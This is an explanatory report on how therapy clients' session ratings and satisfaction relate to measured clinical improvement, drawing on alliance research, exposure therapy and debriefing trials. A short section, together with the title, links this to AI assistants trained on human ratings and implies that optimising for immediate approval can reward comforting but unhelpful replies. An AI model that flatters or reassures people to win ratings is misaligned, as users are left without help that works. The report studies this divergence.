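# Session satisfaction and clinical improvement in therapy, and what their divergence means for AI assistants trained on user ratings

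## What clients rate and how improvement is measured

Psychotherapists and therapy services ask clients to rate their treatment, including whether a session felt comfortable, whether it seemed useful and whether they would recommend the service. They also ask how low, anxious or restricted in daily life clients have been. The two sets of answers overlap only in part, and researchers disagree about how well a good rating indicates real improvement. The same question now arises for AI assistants, which developers train partly on people's ratings of single replies.

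Suppose a client has panic disorder, a condition of sudden attacks of intense fear and dread of the next one, and has stopped taking the bus. In one session her therapist talks through her worries and assures her that her heart is healthy. She goes home relieved and rates the session nine out of ten. A week later they ride a crowded bus together. This is a typical exercise in exposure therapy, in which a person repeatedly faces what they fear without escaping or using protective habits. Her heart pounds for most of the ride, and she rates that session four. Her ratings do not show which session helped her. A lower panic score at the end of treatment would not show this either, because both sessions came before it.

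### Four things that people call satisfaction

Comfort during a session is the most fleeting thing clients rate. Therapists seldom interrupt a conversation to ask about it, but they often ask during exposure therapy. *Mobile App–Guided Exposure Therapy for Panic Disorder With and Without Agoraphobia*, a trial of an app available on prescription in Germany, describes patients who choose situations such as public transport, supermarkets and lifts and log their anxiety while they practise. Elsewhere, clients rate their comfort from memory after the session, for instance on the Smoothness scale of the Session Evaluation Questionnaire, which measures how comfortable, relaxed and safe the session was.

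A rating given just after a session is broader. Clients, and in many studies therapists too, judge whether the session was valuable, effective or deep, where depth means how powerful and valuable they found it. Sukhorukov, Golovanova and Zhukova (2024), in *Session Quality in Psychotherapy and Counseling*, reviewed 60 publications and found no agreed definition of a good session. They distinguish session quality from outcome and accept that a session can be high quality without visible improvement. The scoring on some of the forms they describe would count against the bus ride. On one, for example, feeling more bothered by unpleasant thoughts or feelings is treated as a sign that the session hindered the client.

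Researchers mostly study a client's view of the therapist as the alliance, meaning the bond between them and their agreement on goals and tasks. The Working Alliance Inventory has 36 items, 12 for each of those three parts, and clients answer on a scale from "never" to "always". In the study that *What Works for Whom* reports, patients filled it in after the third session and at seven months, and those in long-term therapy did so again at 36 months. Therapists can also rate the alliance, but their ratings may differ from their clients'. In *Working Alliance in Blended Versus Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioral Treatment*, a comparison of two ways of delivering therapy for depression, patients' and therapists' overall scores were not significantly related. Their ratings agreed moderately on tasks, but showed no reliable agreement on goals or the bond.

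This report reserves the word satisfaction for a client's overall judgement of the service, usually given by questionnaire at or after the end of treatment. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018), since revised to include standards from April 2024, sets the practice for England's public programme for anxiety and depression. Services in the programme give clients one confidential experience questionnaire after the assessment and another at the end of treatment. Very few clients complete them, according to OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on NHS records.

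Clients who respond tend to give high ratings. *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting* reports average ratings out of 10 from about 1,200 clients at the end of treatment: 8.96 for the psychologist, 8.84 for communication, 8.55 for the online platform and 8.61 for willingness to recommend. In *Helping Opioid Use Disorder and PTSD with Exposure (HOPE)*, a small pilot study, clients averaged 27.8 out of 32 on the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire after the first session. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to distinguish clients who are satisfied and recovering from those who are only satisfied. Ratings collected only at the end of treatment also exclude clients who dropped out earlier.

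The panic client gave her ratings of nine and four just after each session, and how comfortable she was influenced them. She might well have liked her therapist equally on both days, and she might give the whole treatment the highest rating when it ends.

### Measuring improvement

An outcome is the change in symptoms, functioning or wellbeing from before treatment to its end or to a later follow-up. Clients supply most of the data by filling in standard questionnaires. For the rest, clinicians interview clients and score their answers on a scale such as the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Researchers repeat the same measures months after the last session to see whether the gains have lasted.

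England's programme measures symptoms at every session, preferably before the session starts. Clients often leave without notice, and those with no final score tend to have improved less, so a service that ignores them will overestimate its success. Measuring at every session lets the service use a client's latest score instead, and NHS England reports that 98.5% of treated patients have outcome data.

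Clients' and clinicians' ratings of depression severity at the start of a trial often have only about a quarter of their variation in common, according to *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression*. *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* pooled 91 randomised trials that had used both sources, and self-reports gave somewhat smaller effects than clinicians' ratings did. This points slightly against the suspicion that clients overstate their improvement because they know they have received treatment.

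Symptom scores can also be misleading. NHS England advises that when a client with post-traumatic stress disorder reports fewer intrusive memories, the therapist should check that this is a real improvement and not the result of avoiding more reminders. Similarly, a person with panic disorder who avoids buses may have fewer attacks for a while.

A drop of a few points is also hard to interpret, because nobody gives exactly the same answers twice. The psychologist Neil Jacobson and his colleagues proposed two tests, which researchers still use. A change is *reliable* if it is larger than the questionnaire's measurement error would easily produce. The calculation, which *The reliability, validity and clinical utility of the Clinical Outcomes* lays out for a ten-item distress scale, goes in three steps:

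- Standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability), where SD is the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores.
- Standard error of a difference between two scores = √2 × standard error of measurement.
- Smallest reliable change = 1.96 × standard error of the difference.

With a standard deviation of 6 points and a reliability of 0.85, the smallest reliable change is 6.4 points, so a score recorded in whole points must fall by at least 7. A reliable improvement is also *clinically significant* if it moves the client's score from the range typical of patients into the range typical of people without the disorder.

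England's programme applies its own version of the two tests. On the Panic Disorder Severity Scale, a score of 8 or more marks a clinical case, and a change of 5 points is reliable. If the panic client started at 15 and finished at 7, she would pass both tests, provided that her depression score ended below its own cut-off and had not reliably risen. If she went from 9 to 7, she would fall below the cut-off without a reliable change. If she went from 22 to 12, she would improve a great deal but still count as a clinical case. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. Of clients who finished a course that month, 68.7% had reliably improved. Of those who had started as clinical cases, 51.2% finished below the cut-offs and 48.4% passed both tests.

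The choice of success criterion also determines which clients count as successes. Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow (2023), in *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy*, applied different criteria to records of 7,064 patients from one English service. When success meant finishing below the cut-offs, 61.5% of patients with mild depression at the start succeeded, compared with 22.9% of those with severe depression. When it meant a reliable drop in both depression and anxiety, the order reversed, with 21.1% of the mild group and 40.6% of the severe group succeeding. Any claim that satisfied clients "improve more" therefore depends on how improvement is defined.

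### Reading r and d

Researchers usually express the link between a rating and an outcome as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a client's rating doesn't help predict how much she improved, while at 1 it would predict her improvement exactly. *Meaningful Associations Redux* follows the custom, which began with the statistician Jacob Cohen, of calling 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

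Suppose the correlation between satisfaction and improvement is 0.28. Squaring it gives 0.078, so about 8% of the variation in improvement between clients is associated with differences in satisfaction.

Few people can picture a share of variance, so statisticians also translate r into proportions. A popular method, which Zhang (2018) explains in *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics*, adds half of r to 50% and subtracts half of r from 50%. For an r of 0.28, this gives 64% and 36%. A reader would take it to mean that 64% of clients in the more satisfied half improve more than the median client, compared with 36% in the less satisfied half. That is correct when both measures have only two values, such as satisfied or not and recovered or not, with half the clients in each. It overstates the link for questionnaire scores that vary by degrees. Li (2018), in *Probability-of-Superiority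 SEM (PS-SEM)*, gives a formula from the psychologist William Dunlap that suits such scores when they follow a bell curve: 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π. For an r of 0.28, this gives 59% and 41%.

| r | Shared variance | Above-median improvement in the higher-rated and lower-rated halves (Dunlap's formula) | The same by the simpler display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% and 47% | 55% and 45% |
| 0.28 | 8% | 59% and 41% | 64% and 36% |
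| 0.50 | 25% | 67% and 33% | 75% and 25% |
| 0.74 | 55% | 77% and 23% | 87% and 13% |

With a correlation of 0.28, about 41 of every 100 clients in the more satisfied half still do worse than the median. As Zhang stresses, these proportions are theoretical, not counts of actual clients. A low correlation can still matter. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* cites a well-known case in which the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was 0.034, which amounted to a fall in risk from 1.71% to 0.93%.

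The other common measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. *Has the Time Come to Stop Using the "Standardised Mean Difference"?* cites a pooled value of 0.72 (strictly g, a close relative of d) for psychotherapy for depression against control conditions. At that size, if scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person ends up better off than about 76% of the control group. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so a d of 0.72 corresponds to an r of 0.34, and an r of 0.28 to a d of 0.58. Even after conversion, a randomised trial gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does, because chance decides who gets the treatment. A correlation between satisfaction and improvement could arise because good sessions make people better, because people who are getting better like their sessions, or because something else raises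 both.

### One person, two answers

The correlation between satisfaction and improvement may partly reflect how clients answer questions, since the same person usually rates both the therapy and the symptoms. A cheerful mood on the day, a habit of giving favorable ratings or a wish not to disappoint the therapist would raise satisfaction and lower reported symptoms together. This can inflate the correlation even where, as in the depression trials, self-reports do not exaggerate the average benefit.

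*Patients' perspective on the therapeutic relationship and session quality* reports a correlation of 0.74 between patients' ratings of the alliance and their ratings of the session, and cites 0.72 from a similar study of therapists' ratings. Meta-analyses find correlations of only 0.23 to 0.31 between alliance and the outcome of whole treatments. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that a session and a treatment are different things to judge. That is surely part of the reason, but the two high correlations may also reflect the fact that, in each, the same person gave both ratings. The 0.74 figure needs some caution, because the paper also reports that four aspects of the relationship, including alliance, jointly explain 30% of the variance in session ratings, whereas a correlation of 0.74 would mean that alliance alone explains about 55%.

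Shared bias is unlikely to fully explain the link between satisfaction and improvement, because the link also appears when improvement is measured by body weight, which does not depend on a patient's mood or politeness. In *Associations between symptom change and treatment satisfaction in specialized eating disorder treatment*, patients whose body mass index had risen were more satisfied, and weight gain predicted satisfaction more strongly than either questionnaire in the same analysis.

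The correlation between ratings and improvement also depends on whose scores a study compares. A *between-client* correlation shows whether clients who generally give high ratings improve more than clients who generally give low ones. A *within-client* correlation shows whether a client does better after sessions they rate above their own average. The two can differ, even in direction. For example, a trusting client might give eights and nines and recover quickly, while a wary one gives fours and fives and recovers slowly. If each makes the most progress after the sessions they liked least, ratings will correlate positively with improvement between the two clients but negatively within each client's therapy.

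Real data show at least part of this pattern. In *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, Gaines and colleagues followed clients and therapists for up to 16 weeks. Clients who on average expected more from therapy also reported a better alliance on average, but rises and falls in a client's expectations did not predict that client's later alliance. A therapist deciding whether to schedule another bus ride needs to know how changes within a client relate to what happens later, which a single questionnaire at the end of treatment cannot show.

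### Ratings as training material for AI

Developers of AI assistants use human ratings to train them. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, then train the assistant to increase the predicted score, called the reward signal. They can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. In both cases, people usually judge a reply on the spot, before anyone can know its lasting effect, much as the panic client did when she rated the reassuring talk a nine.

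### Three views of what ratings are worth

Some researchers and clinicians argue that clients' ratings are a good guide because clients know better than anyone whether a treatment is addressing their problem. Others argue that comfort can mislead, because effective treatment sometimes requires distress and clients will rate a distressing session lower on the day. A third, intermediate view is that the answer depends on what clients rate and when, so ratings of a session's depth, or ratings given after months, may provide information that ratings of comfort do not.

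## The view that clients' ratings are a good guide

People who treat clients' ratings as a good guide think clients know things about their own treatment that therapists miss. A therapist sees only the sessions, but a client also lives through the rest of her week. She knows whether she took the bus on Saturday, and whether she agreed to a plan she never meant to follow.

Alliance researchers support the view with decades of correlations. The psychologist Martin Seligman defended a magazine's survey of former clients as evidence that therapy works. The psychologists Barry Duncan and Scott Miller base their way of practising on clients' answers. In *The Heroic Client*, Miller, Duncan and Sparks (2004) treat the client's own resources as the most important and most neglected factor in success. Duncan and Miller estimate that nearly half of clients drop out and that between a third and two thirds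 gain nothing from therapists' usual methods. They want therapists to identify these clients early and change the treatment with them. In the interview *Barry Duncan on The Heart and Soul of Change*, Duncan complains that most therapists who track progress collect the scores and then decide alone what to do, when he wants them to decide with the client.

### How closely the alliance tracks outcome

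*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent studies of face-to-face therapy, published between 1978 and 2017 and covering more than 30,000 clients. Clients with a better alliance with their therapist tended to have better outcomes at the end of treatment, with a correlation of 0.278. Only 2% of these studies had a negative correlation. The correlation was almost the same, 0.275, across 23 samples of therapy by internet, email, video or phone.

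A 2011 meta-analysis also found a correlation of 0.278. The 2018 analysis includes the older studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match between separate sets of studies would be, and the 105 newer studies gave a slightly lower correlation than the older ones. Still, the link is hard to dismiss as chance, and it accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome.

Clients seem to judge the alliance at least as well as professionals do, but not clearly better. In a stricter model, which allows for several results coming from one study, clients' ratings of the alliance correlated with outcome at 0.25, and therapists' and outside observers' ratings at 0.22. Differences that small could be due to chance.

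The correlation also held when clients did not rate the outcome themselves. It was 0.22 when independent observers rated it, 0.29 when therapists did, and 0.23 when it was measured from records such as rehospitalisation or days sober. So a tendency among clients to give favourable answers on every form probably explains little of the correlation.

Results varied a good deal between studies, and Flückiger and colleagues attribute about 70% of that variation to real differences rather than sampling error. The correlation was weaker in treatment for substance use (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15) than for post-traumatic stress disorder (0.31). It did not differ reliably between schools of therapy. Researchers had also measured the alliance with 39 instruments, and even the four best-established ones share less than half of their variance, so a single correlation makes "the alliance" look more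 uniform than it is.

### Do clients rate therapy well because they are already improving?

The main objection is that clients who are already getting better rate their therapist more highly. Suppose the panic client's job becomes easier after her second session and she starts to sleep. She credits the therapy, reports an excellent alliance in week three and is doing well when the course ends. Her rating would predict her outcome without contributing to it. It would still be a sign that she was improving, but a therapist who worked to raise it would not help her by doing so.

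Alliance ratings from the last few sessions correlated with outcome at 0.30, and ratings from the first five sessions at 0.22, which fits the objection. The difference could also arise simply because measurements taken close together tend to agree more.

In 66 studies, researchers reported the correlation between alliance and outcome both with and without adjusting for factors such as clients' severity at intake and early symptom change. Adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the idea that the alliance is only a by-product of early gains, but researchers can adjust only for factors they measured, and the studies still compare different clients with one another.

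A lagged within-patient analysis gets closer to the question. It compares each client with herself and relates a score at one time to a score at a later time. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, assembled 17 datasets from nine countries, with 5,350 patients, and applied the same model to the first seven sessions in each. Clients usually reported their symptoms before a session and rated the alliance after it. The researchers re-expressed every score as a distance from that client's own average, in units of her own standard deviation, so that generally trusting and generally wary clients could be treated alike. Leaving out the constant and error terms, the model is:

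symptoms before the next session = β₁ × alliance after this session + β₂ × symptoms before this session

The second term deals with the objection by adjusting for any improvement the client already felt on arrival, so β₁ captures only what the alliance rating adds.

The pooled β₁ was −0.065, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.092 to −0.038. After sessions in which clients rated the alliance higher than usual, they came back with slightly fewer symptoms than usual. If a client's symptom score typically varies by 4 points from week to week, an alliance rating one standard deviation above her norm predicts a score about a quarter of a point lower at the next session.

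The objection was also partly right. When clients arrived with more symptoms than usual, they rated the alliance lower at the end of that session, with a coefficient of −0.148. This is more than twice the size of the other effect, but the two are not comparable because clients completed the symptom form about 50 minutes before the alliance form, and the alliance form about a week before the next symptom form. A bad mood on the day could easily affect two answers given within the hour. Flückiger and colleagues conclude that alliance and symptoms influence each other early in therapy, often in an upward spiral.

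The forward effect was also stronger in clients with a better average alliance. β₁ would be roughly −0.09 for a client one standard deviation above the mean and −0.04 for a client one standard deviation below it. The effect was weaker in clients with more severe symptoms. A good session rating is therefore least predictive for distressed clients with a poor alliance, whom therapists most need to assess correctly.

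This does not prove that a better alliance causes improvement. Something else that changes over several weeks, such as a new friendship, could improve the alliance first and the symptoms later. Researchers cannot ethically assign people to a bad alliance to test this. The analysis also covers only early therapy, since treatment ran to more than 14 sessions in 14 of the 17 datasets. It still answers the simplest version of the objection, because a rating adds some information about next week that the client's current symptoms do not.

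### The *Consumer Reports* survey

Seligman relied instead on clients' judgments of their whole treatment. In 1994 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* added questions about mental health to its annual reader questionnaire about cars and services. It sent this version to 180,000 readers. About 22,000 replied, some 7,000 of them answered the mental health questions, and 2,900 of those had seen a mental health professional.

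Seligman, who had advised the magazine on the survey, presented and defended the findings in *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (1995). Among readers whose emotional state had been very poor at the start, 54% said treatment had made things a lot better, and another third said somewhat better. People treated for longer than six months reported more improvement. No type of therapy did better than another for any disorder.

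Seligman used to regard controlled trials as the gold standard, but he says this survey changed his mind. In a trial, researchers assign patients to a treatment that follows a manual and usually stops after about 12 sessions. In ordinary practice, clients pick a therapist they believe in, therapists switch techniques when one fails, and treatment usually continues until the client is much better or gives up. Seligman thinks these choices may help people recover, in which case a trial removes some of the benefit it is meant to measure.

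The magazine's analysts scored each reader's treatment out of 300, with up to 100 points each for help with the original problem, satisfaction with the therapist's treatment, and change in general emotional state. Satisfaction makes up a third of what Seligman calls effectiveness, so researchers cannot use the total score to test whether satisfied clients improve more.

Seligman discusses the criticism that only about 13% of readers replied, and that those who had done well may have been more likely to. He answers that in a check where the magazine paid the postage and compensated people for their time, the return rate rose to 38% and the answers did not differ. This is a good defence, although most people still did not respond. He accepts that the survey probably missed some failures, especially among members of Alcoholics Anonymous, and that everyone in it had chosen to seek help.

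The lack of a control group is more damaging, because people often seek help when they feel at their worst and many would have recovered anyway. Seligman calls the very high improvement rates a "yellow flag" for this reason. He offers several substitutes for a control group. Marriage counsellors got worse results than other professionals with similar clients, which suggests that time and sympathetic attention are not enough. People treated for less than a month averaged 201 points, and those treated for more than two years averaged 241. But if less than a month is close to no treatment, as Seligman proposes, this comparison supports a gain of at most 40 points out of 300 from longer therapy. Clients also decided how long to stay, and those who were benefiting may have stayed longer. Seligman replies that the share who left because their problem was resolved ranged only from 60% to 68% across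 lengths of treatment.

Finally, readers had to remember how they had felt up to three years earlier. Seligman suggests that memory errors may be random, and that a delay lets the "rosy afterglow" of a finished therapy fade. He also notes that people still in therapy after two years scored almost the same as those who had left after two years (245 and 242), so loyalty to a current therapist does not explain the high scores. These points do not rule out the most important error here, which is that people may remember themselves as worse than they were and so report improvement that never happened. Seligman admits that only further research could show whether memory errors are random, and he proposes a better survey, with standard questionnaires before and after treatment and independent diagnosis.

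The survey is decent evidence that most people who sought therapy and replied believed it had helped them, but weak evidence that they were right about the cause. That is harder to judge than whether a car broke down, because a former client cannot see how she would have felt without therapy.

### What therapists miss

Duncan and Miller want therapists to ask clients for ratings during treatment, while there is still time to change it. The best argument for this is that therapists often fail to notice when a client is getting worse. Lambert and Shimokawa (2011), in *Collecting Client Feedback*, estimate that 5% to 10% of adults in clinical trials leave treatment worse off than when they began.

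The best-known test of therapists' judgement is *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure* (2005). The researchers told therapists that about 8% of clients at their clinic deteriorated, and asked them after each session whether that client's treatment would fail. Lambert and Shimokawa report that the therapists predicted failure for only 3 of 550 clients. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, 7.6%, or about 42 people, deteriorated. Trainees had identified one of them and licensed therapists none. An algorithm that compared clients' questionnaire scores with their expected progress caught 85% of the clients who deteriorated, though that figure doesn't count false alarms.

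Therapists often seem to miss a client's deterioration even when it has already happened and needs no forecasting. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, studied a university counselling centre where clients filled in a 45-item distress questionnaire before each session. The centre did not systematically report the scores to therapists. The researchers found 70 cases in which a client had become reliably worse since intake, and read the therapist's notes for that session. The notes recorded a deterioration in 15 cases (21%) and an improvement in two. Among 41 clients whose scores had worsened by at least 30 points from one session to the next, more than twice the threshold for reliable change, therapists recorded the deterioration in 13 cases (32%). Some therapists may have noticed without writing it down, but this seems unlikely to explain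 most of the gap.

These studies strongly support the claim that clients know things their therapists miss. They give weaker support to the claim that session ratings are a good guide, because the clients were reporting how they felt and functioned. They weren't rating how much they liked the therapy, and a client who is getting worse could still give her therapist the highest rating.

Duncan and Miller's system, the Partners for Change Outcome Management System, has clients complete one four-item scale on how they are doing and another on the alliance, normally with the therapist present. The therapist's presence makes the answers easy to discuss, but it may make it harder for clients to criticize. Across three studies with 558 clients, Lambert and Shimokawa found that using the system improved outcomes, with an r of 0.23. A rival system, which Lambert helped to develop, warns therapists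 when a client is off track. It gave an r of 0.25 for those clients, and 0.33 when therapists also received the client's answers about the relationship and other obstacles, and guidance on what to do. Lambert and Shimokawa believe that such systems can halve the number of clients who deteriorate.

These results are encouraging, but they come partly from a developer's review of his own system. A broader meta-analysis cited in that review found that feedback improved clients' mental health much less (d = 0.10, compared with a d of about 0.47 for an r of 0.23). The studies also do not separate the effects of asking about the alliance from those of tracking symptoms or giving therapists advice.

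### Agreement is not comfort

On this view, a good session need not be pleasant. Agreement on tasks is part of the alliance, and the tasks may be hard. For example, a client can endorse the rating item "We agree on what is important for me to work on" while dreading the work.

Flückiger and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a conversation from the fifth session of a treatment for generalised anxiety. The therapist has asked the client to keep a diary of his thoughts, but the client calls it silly, hard work and not much fun, and would rather be told what to do. The therapist neither drops the diary nor insists on it, but asks what bothers the client about it. The client admits that he is afraid of what an honest look at himself might lead to. Flückiger and colleagues write that a strong alliance often results from this kind of negotiation, and that therapists need not simply accept the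 goals a client brings. They advise therapists to address strains in the relationship directly and immediately, which will not always be comfortable for either person.

The panic client could therefore rate the bus ride a four and still report, the same afternoon, that she and her therapist fully agree that she needs to ride buses.

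## The view that comfort can mislead

The panic client may agree that she needs to ride buses but still prefer the sessions in which she and her therapist only talk. If they plan each session by how the last one felt, they may soon give up the bus rides and spend the time on reassurance. Exposure therapists think this would be a mistake, because what calms people fastest often keeps them afraid. Critics of untested therapies worry more broadly that people can sincerely value help that does nothing for them.

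### How relief keeps fear going

Suppose the client's heart starts to pound and she gets off the bus after one stop. Within minutes she feels better. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Next time she will get off sooner, or not get on at all. She also loses the chance to test her belief that she was about to have a heart attack, because when none comes, she can conclude that getting off saved her.

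Asking for reassurance can work the same way. It is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted, distressing thoughts and carry out rituals to relieve them. In the invented example below, a man who left the house with his partner doubts, on his way to work, that he turned off the gas stove. The table shows his fear from 0 to 100 in two versions of the day, one in which he texts her to ask and one in which he has agreed with his therapist not to.

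| Time | If he asks | Fear | If he does not ask | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:10 | The doubt strikes | 70 | The doubt strikes | 70 |
| 8:15 | She replies that she saw him turn it off | 25 | He carries on to work | 80 |
| 8:45 | He wonders if she was really looking | 60 | He still wants to ask | 70 |
| 8:50 | She replies that she is certain | 20 | He starts a task at work | 60 |
| 12:00 | He has asked once more | 20 | He has thought about it less | 35 |
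| 18:00 | The house is fine | 5 | The house is fine | 5 |
| Next day, 8:10 | The doubt returns, and he texts at once | 75 | The doubt returns | 60 |

His partner's first reply cuts his fear by 45 points in five minutes, which is why he will ask again. The relief doesn't last, because he can doubt her memory as easily as his own. The house will still be standing that evening whether or not he asks. If he has asked three times, he can credit the asking, whereas not asking would give him some evidence that the doubt was a false alarm and that it fades without help. At 8:20 he would probably still sincerely give his partner's reply the highest rating available.

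Reassurance can help. If nobody had ever told the panic client that her heart was healthy, she learned something useful in the session she rated nine. It becomes a problem when she asks for the same answer again and again to get rid of a feeling. She might give a nine in both cases, so her therapist could not tell from the rating which was happening.

### What happens in exposure therapy

Exposure therapy reverses this cycle. The therapist first explains the cycle, then works with the client to list the situations she fears or avoids, roughly in order of difficulty. For the panic client, the list might run from standing at a bus stop to riding a full bus alone at rush hour. They also list the things she does to feel safe, such as sitting by the door, carrying a tranquilliser or checking her pulse, because these can keep her from learning that she would have been safe without them.

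Before an exercise, the client says what she expects to happen and how likely she thinks it is. She then enters the situation and stays in it without her usual protections, rating her fear every few minutes. Afterwards, she and the therapist compare what happened with what she predicted. She repeats the exercise between sessions, on other routes and without the therapist, so that she doesn't conclude that buses are safe only with a therapist. In OCD, the client also gives up the ritual, and therapists call the treatment exposure and response prevention. The man with the stove would turn it off once, leave and not text. His partner would agree in advance not to answer questions about it.

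A client can expect to be frightened during much of this treatment, and some therapists hesitate to use it because of that. Researchers disagree about whether her fear has to fall during the session for the exercise to work, but they agree far more about whether the treatment works.

Carpenter, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety and Related Disorders*, pooled 41 randomised trials that compared cognitive behavioural treatments, many of which include exposure, with a placebo. This is a hard test because patients in both groups get attention and some reason to hope. The treatments did better than placebo by 0.56 standard deviations, which would put the average treated patient above about 71% of the placebo group. Treatments that relied mainly on exposure did somewhat better than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance. Wolitzky-Taylor,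 Horowitz and colleagues (2008), in *Psychological Approaches in the Treatment of Specific Phobias*, found that exposure did better than other active psychological treatments for specific phobias, such as fear of spiders or heights.

Relaxation training aims directly at calm, so if comfort were generally a bad guide, exposure should clearly beat it. Montero-Marin and colleagues (2018) compared relaxation with cognitive behavioural therapy across the anxiety disorders. They found signs that relaxation was less effective for OCD and post-traumatic stress disorder, but no clear difference for panic disorder, social anxiety or specific phobias. This challenges the case for exposure less than it seems to, because in one common form, applied relaxation, patients learn to relax quickly and then practise in the situations they fear, so they get some exposure too. Exposure works, and its discomfort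 is no reason to doubt that, but for some disorders a gentler treatment may do about as well.

### Debriefing after difficult births

Psychological debriefing is the best-documented case of people valuing help that did not work. Someone who has just been through a frightening event talks about it, usually once, with a trained listener. *Stress debriefing after childbirth* (Priest, Henderson and colleagues, 2003) describes a structured form in which the listener encourages people to express their reactions and treats those reactions as normal. The aim is to prevent later stress disorders, anxiety and depression. Many hospitals adopted debriefing before there was good evidence for it. In a survey of health trusts in England and Wales around 2000, 36% had formal arrangements to debrief women after childbirth and another 26% planned to introduce them.

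That figure comes from *Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000), which tested the practice at a large maternity hospital in Melbourne. The trial recruited 1,041 women who had given birth by caesarean section or with forceps or vacuum extraction, a group at raised risk of depression, and randomly assigned them to debriefing or a brief visit. Women in the debriefing group spent up to an hour with an experienced midwife before going home, talking about whatever concerned them in the labour and birth. Both groups received a pamphlet on where to find help.

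Six months later, 917 of the women returned a questionnaire. Of those who had received debriefing, 43% rated it very helpful, 51% helpful and only 6% unhelpful. But 17% of them scored as depressed, compared with 14% of the women who had received standard care. The difference could easily be due to chance. The odds ratio was 1.24 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.77), where 1 would mean that debriefing made no difference. The data are therefore consistent with a slight benefit or a fairly serious harm, but not with the one-third cut in depression that the researchers had hoped for.

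The other results were no more encouraging. More of the debriefed women said that depression had been a problem since the birth (28% against 22%), a difference of borderline statistical significance. They also scored worse on seven of eight general health scales, but the difference was significant only on the scale measuring how much emotional problems interfered with work and daily activities.

The women gave these ratings half a year after the session, in the same questionnaire that measured their depression, so waiting a few months does not by itself make ratings trustworthy. Like the *Consumer Reports* readers, the women could not know how they would have felt without the help, and they may have credited the conversation with a recovery that was happening anyway. Debriefing made no difference to the one rating that both groups could give, satisfaction with their hospital care after the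 birth. Among debriefed women, 29% were "very happy" with it, compared with 28% of the others.

The sessions may also have helped the women in a way the researchers did not measure. An hour with a kind and knowledgeable midwife could help a woman understand why she needed an emergency caesarean, and she might reasonably call that helpful whether or not it protected her from depression. Her rating would mislead a hospital only if the hospital took it as evidence that the session prevented depression.

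The hint of harm did not last. Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006), in *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, wrote to the women again four to six years after the birth and found no significant difference between the groups in depression or general health, though only 51% replied. They also report that four of six randomised trials of debriefing after childbirth found no benefit. The two smallest trials did find one, but both had unusually high rates of depression among the women who were not debriefed. Small and her colleagues noted in 2000 that participants in two other trials, one of them with women who had miscarried, had also called debriefing helpful when it did not reduce their psychological problems.

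### Debriefing after road accidents

The evidence of harm is stronger in a smaller trial from Oxford, although it does not include patients' ratings of the debriefing. In *A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing*, Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues (1996) recruited 106 people admitted to the John Radcliffe Hospital after road accidents and offered 54 an hour's debriefing, mostly within two days. Patients went over the accident in detail, and the researcher encouraged them to express emotion, then explained common reactions and advised an early, gradual return to normal travel. After four months, the debriefed group showed no sign of benefit and was worse on two subscales of a symptom questionnaire.

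*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou et al., 2000) reports on 61 of the patients three years later. The debriefed group had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble in everyday life, and enjoyed travelling as passengers less. Most worryingly, among patients who had been highly distressed at the start, with many intrusive memories and much avoidance, those who had been debriefed still had symptoms, while the others had recovered to about the level of patients who had never been very distressed.

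That last comparison rests on only 17 people. The trial had also lost more than 40% of its patients by then, and the debriefed group had worse injuries to their arms and legs. The differences remained after adjusting for injuries, but some were only marginally significant. Together with the four-month results, these findings are a good reason not to offer debriefing routinely after accidents, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm it does.

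The Oxford trial also complicates the case for exposure. Debriefing is not especially comfortable, since patients had to relive the accident in detail soon after it happened, which sounds a little like exposure therapy. Mayou and colleagues suggest that going over the memory so early may interfere with normal recovery or lead patients to dwell on the accident. They recommend practical support at first and structured psychological treatment later for people whose problems persist. A therapist therefore cannot take either distress or comfort as a sign that a session is working.

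### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Between 1939 and 1945, counsellors in two Massachusetts cities visited boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on outings and advised their families. A coin toss decided which boy in each matched pair received this help. McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, traced more than 500 of the boys in middle age. Those who had been helped tended to describe the programme as useful, and her son later recalled on Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that their memories of the counsellors were "overwhelmingly positive". Yet they had done worse than their matched partners on several measures, including repeated crime, signs of alcoholism and early death. However, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, checked records 72 years after the programme ended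 and found no significant difference in mortality between the groups.

### How far these cases go

Someone who trusts clients' ratings can accept all of these results and still object that they show only that people can be satisfied with help that does nothing or does harm. Three programmes cannot show how often that happens, and they are not a random sample. Researchers and critics cite them because the results were surprising, and write less about popular treatments that turn out to work.

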